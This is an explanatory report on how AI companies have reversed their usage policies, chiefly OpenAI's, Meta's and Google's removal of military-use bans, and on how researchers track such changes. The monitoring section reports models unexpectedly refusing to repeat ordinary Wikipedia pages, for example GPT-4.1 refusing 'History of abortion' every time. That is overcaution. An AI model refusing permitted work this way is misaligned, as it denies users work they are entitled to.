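# How AI companies have reversed their own usage policies, and what predicts it

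## What a usage policy is and what counts as reversing one

AI companies publish rules on how people may use their products and how the companies themselves may use people's data. OpenAI has such rules for ChatGPT, Anthropic for Claude, Google for Gemini, xAI for Grok, and Meta for its own models. Most of these rules are not required by law, and the company that writes and enforces them can also change them. Since 2018, several companies have changed their rules on military use, sexual content, political campaigning and chat data. Some changes allowed things the company had previously banned, while others added new bans.

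A usage policy, also called an acceptable use policy, is a company's published rules on what people may and may not use its AI products for. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) treats these policies as legally binding. The lists of "out-of-scope" uses in the technical notes that developers publish with a model, by contrast, are only advice.

### Where companies write their restrictions

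Restrictions also appear in at least five other places, and they differ a good deal in force.

| Where the restriction sits | Whom it binds | Who enforces it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Everyone who uses the products | The company, by limiting or closing accounts | The company, by publishing a new version |
| Statement of principle | The company itself | The company | The company, at any time |
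| Model license | Anyone who downloads the model | The company, if it can find violators | The company, for its next model |
| Privacy terms | Mainly the company, in how it handles data | The company and data protection regulators | The company, within privacy law |
| Customer contract | The company and one customer | Either party | Both parties, though the company may keep the right to update the usage policy alone |
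| Product settings | Whoever uses the product | The software | The company; users can switch some settings |

A usage policy binds people because contracts include it. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), its contract with each individual user, include the usage policy. Anthropic (2024) also included the policy in a contract for businesses that use Claude through Google's cloud, and kept the right to update it. Anthropic can therefore change what those businesses have agreed to by changing a web page. Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* covers anyone who submits inputs, including people who use Claude through another company's product. An Anthropic team monitors use and may warn users or slow down, suspend or cut off their accounts.

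A statement of principle is stronger once a company writes it into a binding document. OpenAI did this in November 2026, when its *Usage policies* (2026) began requiring customers to comply with the national security principles it had published separately.

Licenses matter for models that anyone can download and run. Twelve of the 30 developers in Klyman's survey released their main model this way. These developers have few ways to see what people do with copies on their own machines. The licenses also rest on copyright law, and it is unclear whether that law covers AI models.

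Contracts can also loosen the general rules. Anthropic reserves the right to tailor restrictions for government customers where it judges the safeguards adequate, and its *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes exceptions it wrote for selected agencies. OpenAI grants approved partners exceptions case by case. When it tightened some rules, its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) stated that express permissions in existing agreements still apply. Outsiders seldom see these contracts, and Klyman could not tell how far they alter the published policies.

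Settings may matter most for ordinary users, because the default largely determines what happens to their data. For *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) read the November 2025 terms of six chatbots. Five of the six companies, all but Google, said they would train models on users' conversations unless the user opted out. In a survey of 211 chatbot users cited by Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025) in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, only 7 percent had opted out.

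### What counts as a reversal

A reversal is a change by which a company permits what it had publicly ruled out, or rules out what it had publicly permitted or promised. It can take several forms:

- A deleted ban. OpenAI removed a line against "military and warfare" uses in January 2024. A company can delete a limit on itself in the same way: in December 2023 the French developer Mistral dropped a statement that it did not collect private or customer data, as Tao and colleagues found.
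- A narrowed ban. In Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), the company replaced a ban on all lobbying and campaign content with bans on deception, disruption and voter targeting.
- An exception for one customer, while the general policy still forbids the use to everyone else.
- A changed default, as when a service stops asking users to opt in to training and makes them opt out.
- A loosening that the company announces and then withdraws, as OpenAI did with erotica for adults.
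- A tightening. OpenAI's November 2026 policy requires prior approval for services that resell direct access to its models.

A tightening is a reversal only if it takes away something the company had openly allowed or promised, which is often hard to establish. Pandit and colleagues found that all six sets of terms they studied listed prohibitions and none stated what users were entitled to do. Tightenings still belong in the record, because without them every company would appear only to loosen its rules.

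The definition is hard to apply when a company describes a rewrite as a clarification. In its log entry for January 2024, OpenAI said the update made the policy "clearer", though the same update removed the line on military use. The practical test is to compare the old and new wording and check whether any particular use is treated differently. In its August 2025 post, Anthropic acknowledged narrowing its political ban but maintained that its new language on law enforcement did not change "what is allowed or prohibited".

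Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) is harder to classify. The company wrote that most of the changes "are intended to clarify existing rules", which may well be accurate but still allows for some that loosen them. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, reported that political campaigns no longer face a blanket ban on personalized vote targeting, and that journalism has left the list of high-risk uses, which carry extra requirements. Both look like real changes. Anthropic had named voter targeting as a prohibited use in 2025, and the current section on democratic processes does not list it. Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, found journalism among the high-risk uses in the version they collected in November 2025.

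The same comparison can also show that a policy became stricter. The OpenAI policy that Davidson and colleagues quote required customers to get approval for "national security or intelligence purposes". The current rule also requires approval for law enforcement. OpenAI describes this as incorporating existing principles, but the requirement is new to a police department that had read only the usage policy.

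Readers also make the opposite mistake of treating a rewording as a reversal. When OpenAI reworded its rule on legal and medical advice in October 2025, some lawyers celebrated it as a ban on AI legal advice. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025), the change was mostly in wording, and ChatGPT continued to draft contracts for anyone who asked.

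Failing to enforce a rule is not the same as reversing it. From late December 2025, people used Grok to make sexualized images of women and children, at least 20,000 by the count that Davidson and colleagues cite. xAI's terms prohibited such images of children, and the company had promised to suspend offenders, yet in early January the researchers saw little sign of action. Because xAI had not withdrawn the rule, this was a failure of enforcement, which can do as much harm as a reversal. It would become a reversal if the company publicly gave up the rule or deliberately offered a product that did what the rule forbids.

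Even that distinction can be unclear. Davidson and colleagues consider OpenAI's January 2026 launch of ChatGPT Health "somewhat at odds" with its service terms, which disclaim any use in diagnosis or treatment. But a health information service could stop short of diagnosis, so this case is probably better left open.

### How outsiders find changes

The companies' own records are the easiest source to start with. They show that a policy changed and when, but they are less reliable on what changed. OpenAI's changelog has fourteen entries from February 2021 to October 2026, most a sentence or two long. Four use the word "clarify" or a related word, and none mentions the deletion of the military ban. Anthropic emails customers when it updates its usage policy and keeps superseded versions online. Both companies published their latest policies at least 30 days before they took effect.

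Researchers use web archives to track changes in the wording itself. Tao and colleagues used the Wayback Machine, a public archive of past web pages, to recover 74 versions of privacy policies from providers in five countries. They split each version into sentences and paired every unmatched old sentence with its closest new one. If the two were similar enough, they labeled the pair a modification, and if not, a deletion. They counted leftover new sentences as additions. They found 3,463 edits up to August 2025. The study left out usage policies, so it only provides evidence about data terms. The Wayback Machine also captures pages at irregular intervals, so an archived copy may date from some time after the change.

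Open Terms Archive, a project that automatically records companies' terms, narrows that gap. Its current generative AI collection covers 56 documents from 12 services. It has captured them twice a day since November 11, 2025, so outsiders can date an edit to within about half a day. The collection follows the terms that apply in the European Union, which may differ from the American ones. An earlier volunteer collection, *Generative AI Contrib*, covered 141 documents from 48 services and ran from September 2023 to December 2025.

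None of this helps when a company changes its product but not its policy text. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system built to detect such changes by tracking refusals, the cases in which a model declines a request. The researchers took 401 topics from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, and added 20 that are heavily censored on the Chinese web. They matched the 421 topics to 3,121 Wikipedia pages and kept the text of each page fixed so that only the models could vary. Every two weeks, the system asks models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek to repeat each page, and records which requests fail. DeepSeek's model gets the pages in both English and Chinese. A separate weekly run tests OpenAI's moderation filter, a program that flags harmful text.

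Refusals were rare overall, ranging from 1.2 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 to 3.9 percent for its older GPT-4.1. GPT-5's lower rate matched what OpenAI had announced, but other shifts matched no announcement. Between August 18 and September 1, 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on one topic concerning Israel rose from 20 to 60 percent. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from zero to 20 percent.

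Two newly refused pages accounted for that second jump, so it may have been due to chance. Dai and colleagues therefore tested several pages 100 times each on GPT-4.1, which had shown a similar spike. The model refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused an unrelated control page. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had previously repeated that page.

This is decent evidence that outsiders can detect unannounced changes in how a model behaves, but much weaker evidence that the company decided to make them. The researchers note that Texas was passing a bill on abortion medication that same week, but say they can only speculate about a connection. A routine model update could have had the same effect.

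### How much the documents cover, and how clearly

Klyman's survey is the fullest early count. As of April 2024, the 30 developers' policies contained 127 distinct restrictions between them. Anthropic had 69, OpenAI 46, and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates six. Nine developers, all startups, restricted political uses such as campaigning and lobbying, while Amazon, Google and Meta did not. Seven developers restricted weapons uses. Developers rarely disclosed how they enforced their policies. The counts are now out of date (OpenAI alone has logged three updates since), but developers' policies are still uneven.

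Davidson and colleagues compared five AI providers' terms in November 2025. All five prohibited illegal activity, incitement to violence and harm to children. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had rules on weapons, and only Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google had rules against sexually explicit content in general. Anthropic's terms were the most extensive, and the researchers call Google's "broad, vague, and light touch". They also write that terms typically become stricter over time, but they collected the terms only once, so their data cannot support this claim.

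Pandit and colleagues found that none of the six providers they studied explained which violations lead to suspension and which to termination. All six promised 30 days' notice of new terms but reserved the right to change the service itself without notice. The researchers argue that such terms may be unfair under EU consumer law. Tao and colleagues studied vagueness in AI companies' privacy policies and found that about 75 percent of sentences in 2025 contained a hedging word such as "might", only slightly more than the 72 percent for ordinary software in 2021.

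Anthropic and OpenAI will appear often in a tally of reversals partly because they have put more rules in writing. A company can't reverse a rule it never had, and it can reinterpret a vague one without changing the text.

### What might drive a change

Companies usually give reasons, and the reasons tend to be general. Anthropic cited user feedback, product changes, regulatory developments and enforcement priorities in 2025. OpenAI writes that it updates its rules so that they are not "overly restrictive" or to protect users better. Such statements can be true and still omit the main cause. The candidate drivers, meaning causes that might help explain a given change, are these:

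- Rivals already permit the use, or have just begun to.
- The old rule costs the company revenue by blocking a product or a group of customers.
- A powerful buyer, most obviously a government, wants different terms.
- Politics shifts, and a rule that was once uncontroversial attracts hostility.
- Regulators or courts investigate, sue or issue orders.
- Staff or advocacy groups object.
- The company learns from experience that misuse is rarer or more common than it expected, or that the rule blocks harmless work.

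Several of these can operate at once, and timing alone is rarely enough to tell them apart. Tao and colleagues compared the timing of privacy policy edits with that of 18 product launches and regulatory actions. OpenAI expanded its disclosures a month after Italy banned ChatGPT in March 2023, and xAI added a section for Europe nearly three months after Irish regulators went to court in August 2024. A US executive order on AI had no visible effect. The researchers call launches and regulators "the primary drivers" in their abstract, but in the body they are more careful and treat the matches as correlations. A company's lawyers may have started drafting an edit well before the event that seems to explain it.

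## OpenAI removes its ban on military use

OpenAI's removal of its ban on military use is a useful first case for distinguishing these drivers, because the company explained its decision at the time and some of the contracts that followed are now public. OpenAI rewrote its usage policy on January 10, 2024, changing the relevant wording as follows.

| | Before January 10, 2024 | After |
|---|---|---|
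| General rule | No "activity that has high risk of physical harm" | Do not "use our service to harm yourself or others" |
| Weapons | Bans "weapons development" | Bans using the service to "develop or use weapons" |
| Military | Bans "military and warfare" | No mention |

Read literally, the old rule barred militaries from using ChatGPT even for paperwork. The new rule allows military work that doesn't involve weapons or injury. Its ban on weapons is slightly broader than the old one because it covers using them as well as developing them.

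OpenAI did not announce the deletion or list it in its changelog. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* revealed it within days.

OpenAI gave two explanations in under a week. Niko Felix, a spokesperson, told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember, such as "Don't harm others", now that ordinary users could build their own versions of ChatGPT. Felix would not say whether that principle ruled out all military use. In a later email, Felix added that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and that the update would give it "the ability to have these discussions". The company told The Washington Times (2024) that it "was not clear" whether the old policy allowed such projects.

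Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, made the same case on January 16 at the World Economic Forum in Davos. In an interview for Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024), she said the old policy was "essentially a blanket prohibition on military" and had led many people to think it ruled out uses OpenAI wanted to see. She mentioned early talks with the government about preventing veteran suicide, and said OpenAI would keep its bans on developing weapons, destroying property and harming people.

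The second explanation is more convincing. The old ban was easy to read and apply, but it excluded work OpenAI wanted to do. Instead of adding a sentence to exempt cybersecurity and health care, which would have solved that problem, the company removed the whole ban.

Bloomberg also reported that the project was a contest called the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA had announced the year before, while the ban was still in force. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were helping with it too. OpenAI may have thought that repairing open-source software did not count as military use.

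### How much the old ban had restricted

The ban had probably restricted military use less than its wording suggests. In March 2023, an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes maps and satellite images for the US military, said publicly that the agency expected to use "some of that ChatGPT sort of stuff". *Can the Pentagon Use ChatGPT?* (2023) reports that when The Intercept asked OpenAI how it would enforce its policy in that case, a spokesperson sent a link to the policy and declined to comment further.

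Military users could also get around the ban through Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which resells OpenAI's models and has long worked for the military. In October 2023, a Microsoft employee pitched OpenAI's tools at a Pentagon training seminar. According to The Intercept's *Microsoft Pitched OpenAI's DALL-E as Battlefield Tool for U.S. Military* (2024), one slide suggested using the image generator DALL-E to help train battle management systems, the software that commanders use to follow a battle and coordinate strikes. Microsoft said it had not begun any such work, and that its own usage policies would apply if the Pentagon used OpenAI's tools through a Microsoft contract. OpenAI also presented at the seminar, but said it had no part in Microsoft's pitch and had sold nothing to the Defense Department.

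If Microsoft was right about the contracts, OpenAI's ban never applied to military customers who bought the same model from Microsoft. This route became important in August 2024, when Microsoft and the data company Palantir agreed to supply AI services centered on OpenAI's GPT-4 to defense and intelligence agencies on classified systems (Fortune, 2024).

### From drone defense to "all lawful uses"

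On December 4, 2024, almost eleven months after the deletion, OpenAI announced its first large defense partnership. It would work with Anduril, a maker of drones and other military hardware, on systems to stop hostile drones. Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024) reported that OpenAI's models would be trained on Anduril's data so that they could help "detect, assess and respond to" aerial threats. Some employees raised ethical concerns internally. GZERO Media reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, stood by the deal and said the company was proud to help protect soldiers.

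The January 2024 wording did not distinguish defensive weapons from offensive ones, so the partnership depended on a narrow definition of a weapon. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military technology, had already told The Intercept in January that the new wording left room for OpenAI to support military operations as long as it did not develop weapons "narrowly defined".

In June 2025, the Pentagon awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million for prototypes. The award notice, reproduced by the contracts database HigherGov, describes work "in both warfighting and enterprise domains". OpenAI's announcement, quoted by The Washington Times, described helping to transform the department's "administrative operations". The Pentagon initially committed just under $2 million, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The journalist Jack Poulson explains that the Pentagon favors this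 type of contract for AI work and that such contracts are exempt from disclosure in the federal spending database, which makes them hard to track from outside.

On February 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would offer ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon program that gives military staff access to chatbots. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful uses", and that OpenAI agreed after months of deliberation over whether employees would accept it. OpenAI supplied the same ChatGPT that civilians use, so the model could still refuse some requests.

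Three days later, Bloomberg reported that a Pentagon trial of drone swarms was using OpenAI's models. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that any use of its open-source models in the trial would have to comply with its usage policy. Sarah Shoker, in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, points out that this reply settles very little. The policy bans weapons work but doesn't make clear whether a voice-command tool inside a drone swarm is part of a weapon. OpenAI also has few ways to check whether people using a downloadable model comply with the policy.

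### The agreement for classified networks

On February 27, 2026, Altman announced a deal to put OpenAI's models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Hours earlier, he had publicly backed Anthropic, which was refusing to drop two limits on military use of its models (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, sets three "red lines" that bar the Pentagon from using OpenAI's models to conduct mass surveillance of Americans, direct autonomous weapons, or automate high-stakes decisions.

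The contract language that OpenAI published is weaker. It allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes" and then lists restrictions, most of which refer to existing law. The weapons clause bars the model from directing autonomous weapons on its own only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", a condition that the announced red line did not include.

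OpenAI replies that the contract is only one layer of protection. It runs the models in the cloud rather than on military devices, keeps control of the filters around them, and has staff with security clearances working alongside the users. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on the device itself. This argument is reasonable for a drone that must act without a connection, but less reassuring for a cloud model that selects targets and passes them to other systems.

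OpenAI also maintains that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so the government could not expand what it is allowed to do by changing them. The published extract only partly supports this, because it gives a date for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons but not for the "applicable law" and "Department policy" it mentions elsewhere. Unpublished clauses may be more specific.

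The surveillance terms drew the most criticism. The first version barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information", which would have left out location records, browsing histories and financial data that the government buys from brokers, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Altman went back to the Pentagon to rework the text, and on March 2 OpenAI published two more clauses. One bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system to spy on Americans at home, and the other extends this to commercially acquired data. OpenAI said the Pentagon had also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement. Altman told employees that the company should not have rushed the announcement, which "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

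Several critics thought the new text was still too loose. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) focused on the word "intentionally". US agencies have long collected Americans' data while spying on foreigners, and they consider this "incidental" collection legal. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would count compiling dossiers from existing databases as "surveillance". (Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.) Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Justice Department, said only releasing the contract would clear things up.

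OpenAI declined to release it. Its head of national security, Katrina Mulligan, told one questioner that the Pentagon had "no legal authority" to analyze commercially available data at scale. A declassified 2022 intelligence report, however, describes the Pentagon collecting such data. Mulligan's mistake matters because OpenAI's confidence rested partly on its view of what the law already forbids.

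### What the contracts show

More contract documents became public in September 2026. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, that the news site obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The documents cover the prototype deals that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each made in mid-2025, worth up to $200 million apiece, and some later amendments.

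The four deals share much of their language. Each company agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". Each also agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, brief it on coming models, forecast risks and take part in simulated crises. In return, the companies could receive briefings on military missions and threats, in the stated hope of refining the models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". Anthropic signed these terms months before its dispute with the Pentagon.

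An OpenAI amendment dated February 27, 2026, goes further by providing for company engineers who "can be deployed to warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that run US military operations. OpenAI had announced that its engineers would help the government, and presented them mainly as a safeguard. The amendment suggests that they are there at least as much to make the system work. The government redacted all of the amendment's section on "System Oversight", so outsiders cannot check the protection that OpenAI relies on most. The Intercept found no such section in the xAI and Google documents, but it was still waiting for those companies' classified-network contracts, so the comparison is weak evidence for now.

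The most disputed passage in OpenAI's contract asks for a model with "minimal refusal rates". It appears in a version labeled P00003, according to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026). A separate page shows that both sides signed a version with that label on February 6. OpenAI and the Pentagon say the released text was an early draft, and OpenAI says it rejected the clause.

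Both accounts have some support. The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and none of the documents were marked as drafts. A government lawyer first confirmed that the text was the signed version, then withdrew that confirmation hours later, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI. But a draft and a final version could easily carry the same label, and agencies do release the wrong files. OpenAI's own statement establishes that the Pentagon asked for the clause. It is still unclear whether OpenAI ever accepted it. If it did, its assurance on February 28 that it was "unwilling to remove key technical safeguards" would be hard to believe.

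### How the public weapons ban fits

In July 2026, OpenAI announced general rules for this kind of work in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). The rules also apply to the existing Pentagon deal. The table compares them with the red lines and the contract.

| Subject | Red line, February 2026 | Published contract wording | Principles, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
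| Autonomous weapons | No use to direct them | No independent direction where law or policy requires human control | No autonomous targeting without "appropriate levels of human authorization" and limits set by people |
| Domestic surveillance | No mass surveillance | No intentional surveillance, including with purchased data | No "unauthorized or unconstrained" collection, analysis or monitoring |
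| High-stakes decisions | No automated ones | No decisions that existing rules reserve for a person | None without appropriate human judgment and accountability |

The principles are plainly more permissive on autonomous weapons than the red lines, although OpenAI calls the red lines "consistent with" them. The principles say that human judgment "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action", provided that people decide the types of target, the area, the duration and other constraints. A system could meet that standard and still direct an autonomous weapon. The principles also allow offensive operations and say that no firm line separates offense from defense. OpenAI had relied on roughly that distinction in 2024, when it presented its military work as cybersecurity, care for veterans and protection against drones.

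OpenAI's usage policy still bans "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons", and the same wording was in force when the company signed the February agreement. Many of a military's lawful purposes involve weapons, so the ban and the agreement appear to conflict.

OpenAI has not explained how it reconciles the weapons ban with its Pentagon contract, but the most likely explanation is that the Pentagon has an exception. OpenAI gives national security as its example of the exceptions it grants to approved partners. On this reading, the ban applies to the public and to customers without approval, while the Pentagon is bound by its contract and the principles. An OpenAI spokesperson who defended the contract to The Intercept cited the three red lines but not the weapons ban. In a reply to Amnesty International, OpenAI (2026) likewise described its policy-level restrictions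 as applying to "commercial users". OpenAI may instead read "weapons use" narrowly enough to exclude planning and target selection. Either way, someone who read only the list of prohibited uses would misunderstand what the company allows.

### Whether the vagueness is deliberate

Shoker led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years and often gave feedback on its military rules before leaving in June 2025. In an essay, Shoker argues that AI companies have no coherent policies on military use, and that their vague, frequently changing rules let leaders "preserve 'optionality'", or stay free to decide later. The essay traces OpenAI's path from a complete ban in 2021 to thinly worded rules in 2024 and the "all lawful purposes" clause in 2026. It draws only on public reporting, so it offers no internal evidence of what the leadership intended.

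The argument fits the 2024 rewrite well. OpenAI said it wanted clarity, but its spokesperson would not say whether the new rule covered all military use. The spokesperson also said the update was meant to allow discussions of national security work, which is close to what Shoker alleges. Shoker noted that OpenAI had ruled out only using its models to "direct" autonomous weapons, and predicted that the company would accept them as part of such weapons and look for a carve-out. The July principles, under which uses related to targeting are "not categorically disallowed", largely confirm this prediction.

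Some of the vagueness has an innocent explanation, since short, general rules suit a product with hundreds of millions of users. The principles are also some evidence against Shoker's argument. In five pages, OpenAI defines mass domestic surveillance and openly states that it may support offensive operations. A company that cared only about keeping its options open would have had little reason to put that in writing.

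OpenAI's rules are clearer than they were in 2024, but its leaders still have most of their freedom to decide what is "appropriate". The company plans to settle hard cases one at a time and build up a body of "case law", which it promises to share with its staff. It also promises to communicate any changes to the principles themselves, but it has not promised to publish its decisions in individual cases.

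### What drove the changes

Government demand is the best-supported driver of the 2024 deletion, because OpenAI itself named work with DARPA as a reason. Defense and intelligence officials had also been discussing ChatGPT publicly since early 2023. Whether revenue was a motive is harder to assess. OpenAI said in April 2024 that it had not yet sold anything to the Defense Department, and its first direct contract came 17 months after the deletion. That contract was worth up to $200 million, a small amount for a company whose annualized revenue was $10 billion in June 2025, as reported by The Express Tribune. OpenAI may well have had larger contracts in mind, since Microsoft had earned tens of billions of dollars from defense and intelligence work, but no public document shows that it did.

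Competition doesn't explain the deletion well, because Google kept its own ban until the following year. Competition had more influence by 2026. Google and xAI had accepted "all lawful uses" before OpenAI did, and Albergotti reported that some OpenAI employees wanted the company on GenAI.mil to keep xAI's chatbot, Grok, from gaining an advantage. The Pentagon was also showing, through its treatment of Anthropic, what could happen to a company that refused. OpenAI says that it wanted to "de-escalate" the conflict between the Pentagon and Anthropic, and that it had held back from classified work until its safeguards were ready. Both may be true, but neither explains why OpenAI made the deal within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. By May, the Pentagon had signed classified-network deals with at least six other companies, according to DW. The Decoder reported that these deals allow "lawful operational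 use".

Opposition from staff and the public had modest effects. Worry about how employees would react seems to have delayed the GenAI.mil deal by months, but staff objections did not stop the Anduril partnership. The backlash in late February led OpenAI to change its surveillance terms within three days, and Altman acknowledged the criticism.

OpenAI's written rules tended to come after the work they covered. The DARPA contest came before OpenAI deleted its ban, and the classified-network agreement came four months before the principles that now govern it. The dates also show that OpenAI did not delete the ban to match Google or to carry out the 2025 contract, which did not yet exist. They don't show whether OpenAI was already planning to sell to the military in January 2024 or moved there one deal at a time.

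## Meta and Google drop their limits on military use

Google's limit on military work was older than OpenAI's, and it began with a staff protest. In 2018, Google was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, a program that used AI to analyze drone surveillance footage as part of selecting targets. Thousands of employees signed a petition in April asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work. Dozens resigned in May, according to Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. Google then said it would not renew the contract. Days later, on June 7, Pichai published a set of AI principles with a list of four "applications we will not pursue":

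- Technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm. Where the risk of harm was material, Google would go ahead only if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.
- Weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to ...".
- Technologies that gather or use information for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".
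- Technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

The weapons clause depended on a technology's principal purpose, so Google could still sell cloud storage or office software to an army. Pichai wrote that the company would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue, according to *Google rules out using artificial intelligence for weapons*. Google also said it would consider whether it was providing general-purpose tools or developing custom ones. Pichai called the principles "concrete standards" in a passage quoted by Digital Trends, but CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* pointed out that he didn't specify how anyone would hold Google to them.

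This is the clearest case of advocacy creating a restriction. The petition, the resignations, the decision on Maven and the pledge all came within about ten weeks. No law required the pledge, and it cost Google business. Later in 2018, Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. (It also lacked some of the required security certifications, so the pledge may not have been decisive.)

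The protesters built on earlier policies and promises. CBS News reported that Google had developed a patchwork of policies on these questions over the years. Alex Turner, a researcher who left Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, in 2026, writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that the lab's founders sold it to Google in 2014 on a promise that the military would never use its AI. The protest turned these private understandings into a public commitment.

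### Meta makes an exception for five governments

Meta's ban on military use was one item in the acceptable use policy for Llama, a family of models that anyone can download. The policy forbade uses related to espionage and to "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications", as quoted by NDTV.

On November 4, 2024, Meta announced that US defense and national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama. It made similar arrangements for the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the four closest intelligence partners of the United States. The ban on military use remained in place for everyone else. In September 2025, Meta extended the offer to several European and Asian allies and to NATO and EU institutions.

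*Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024), the announcement, named 14 partner companies, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril, but did not mention the ban. Some of the work it described was mundane, such as Oracle's use of Llama to summarize aircraft maintenance documents. But Scale AI was adapting the model to help with "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities", which is clearly military work. Meta was an investor in Scale AI (Fortune, 2024).

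Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, gave two main reasons. First, he said Meta owed part of its success to American values and wanted to support the security of the country and its allies. Second, he expected one open-source AI standard to spread around the world, as the operating system Linux had, and argued that democracies would be safer if it were American rather than Chinese. Meta also had a commercial interest in this outcome, since Llama was the leading American candidate.

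Three days earlier, on November 1, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had used an older version of Llama to build ChatBIT, a chatbot for military use. Meta replied that any such use was unauthorized. Clegg did not mention the report, but it gave Meta a good argument for the exception, because the ban had not stopped the Chinese researchers and was still holding back American contractors who obeyed the license.

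The report probably did not cause the exception. By November 4, Lockheed Martin had already built Llama into its own systems and Scale AI was already adapting it, which Meta could hardly have arranged over a weekend. The decision must have come earlier, though the report may have influenced when and how Meta announced it.

### Google deletes its weapons and surveillance clauses

Google followed on February 4, 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, announced new principles partway through *Responsible AI*, a blog post mainly about the company's annual report on managing AI risks. The new principles were three broad aims: bold innovation, responsible development, and collaboration. Hassabis and Manyika did not mention that Google had removed the list of four excluded applications.

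Google removed the clauses on weapons and surveillance entirely but kept traces of the other two. It wrote that its work would "stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", and that it would assess whether the benefits of specific work "substantially outweigh potential risks". In 2018, the risk-benefit test applied only to risky projects that the other clauses did not already rule out. Now Google would apply it to weapons and surveillance as well.

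Hassabis and Manyika justified the update by citing global competition for AI leadership. "We believe democracies should lead in AI development," they wrote, adding that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

This is a reasonable argument for working with democratic governments, including their armed forces, but a weaker one for the change Google made. Meta had used similar reasoning to make an exception for five named countries, whereas Google removed its limits for every customer. It also isn't obvious why democratic leadership in AI would require dropping a ban on surveillance that violates international norms. Turner similarly objects that even if democracies must adopt military AI to survive, a company can supply missile defense while refusing to support autonomous targeting without human control.

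Hassabis explained his thinking more fully at a summit in Paris the following week, telling Axios (2025) that AI becomes harder to keep safe the more it becomes a race, and that rules only work when most nations agree to them. Google could have kept its pledge whatever other countries did, because the pledge was about what Google itself would build, though someone who believes what Hassabis said might see little point in one company's pledge.

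Parul Koul, a Google engineer and president of the Alphabet Workers Union, told Wired that the company had dropped its commitment without consulting employees or the public. Human Rights Watch argued that the change showed why voluntary principles cannot replace binding law.

Hassabis has since told staff that "nothing's changed" about the principles. Turner says this cannot be true, because Hassabis co-wrote the announcement of the version without the prohibitions. Google still reviews sensitive projects and sometimes turns them down, so Hassabis may have meant that its judgment is the same as before. A company that judges each case individually can reach the same decisions as one with a fixed rule, but outsiders no longer have a rule to check those decisions against.

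### Why Google changed its principles

Google's stated reason leaves room for at least four other explanations.

OpenAI had deleted its military ban 13 months before Google dropped its limits. In November 2024, Meta made its exception and Anthropic agreed to offer Claude to US defense and intelligence agencies, as *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* reported. Google was the last of the four to relax its limits on military use, so competition explains its decision much better than it explains OpenAI's.

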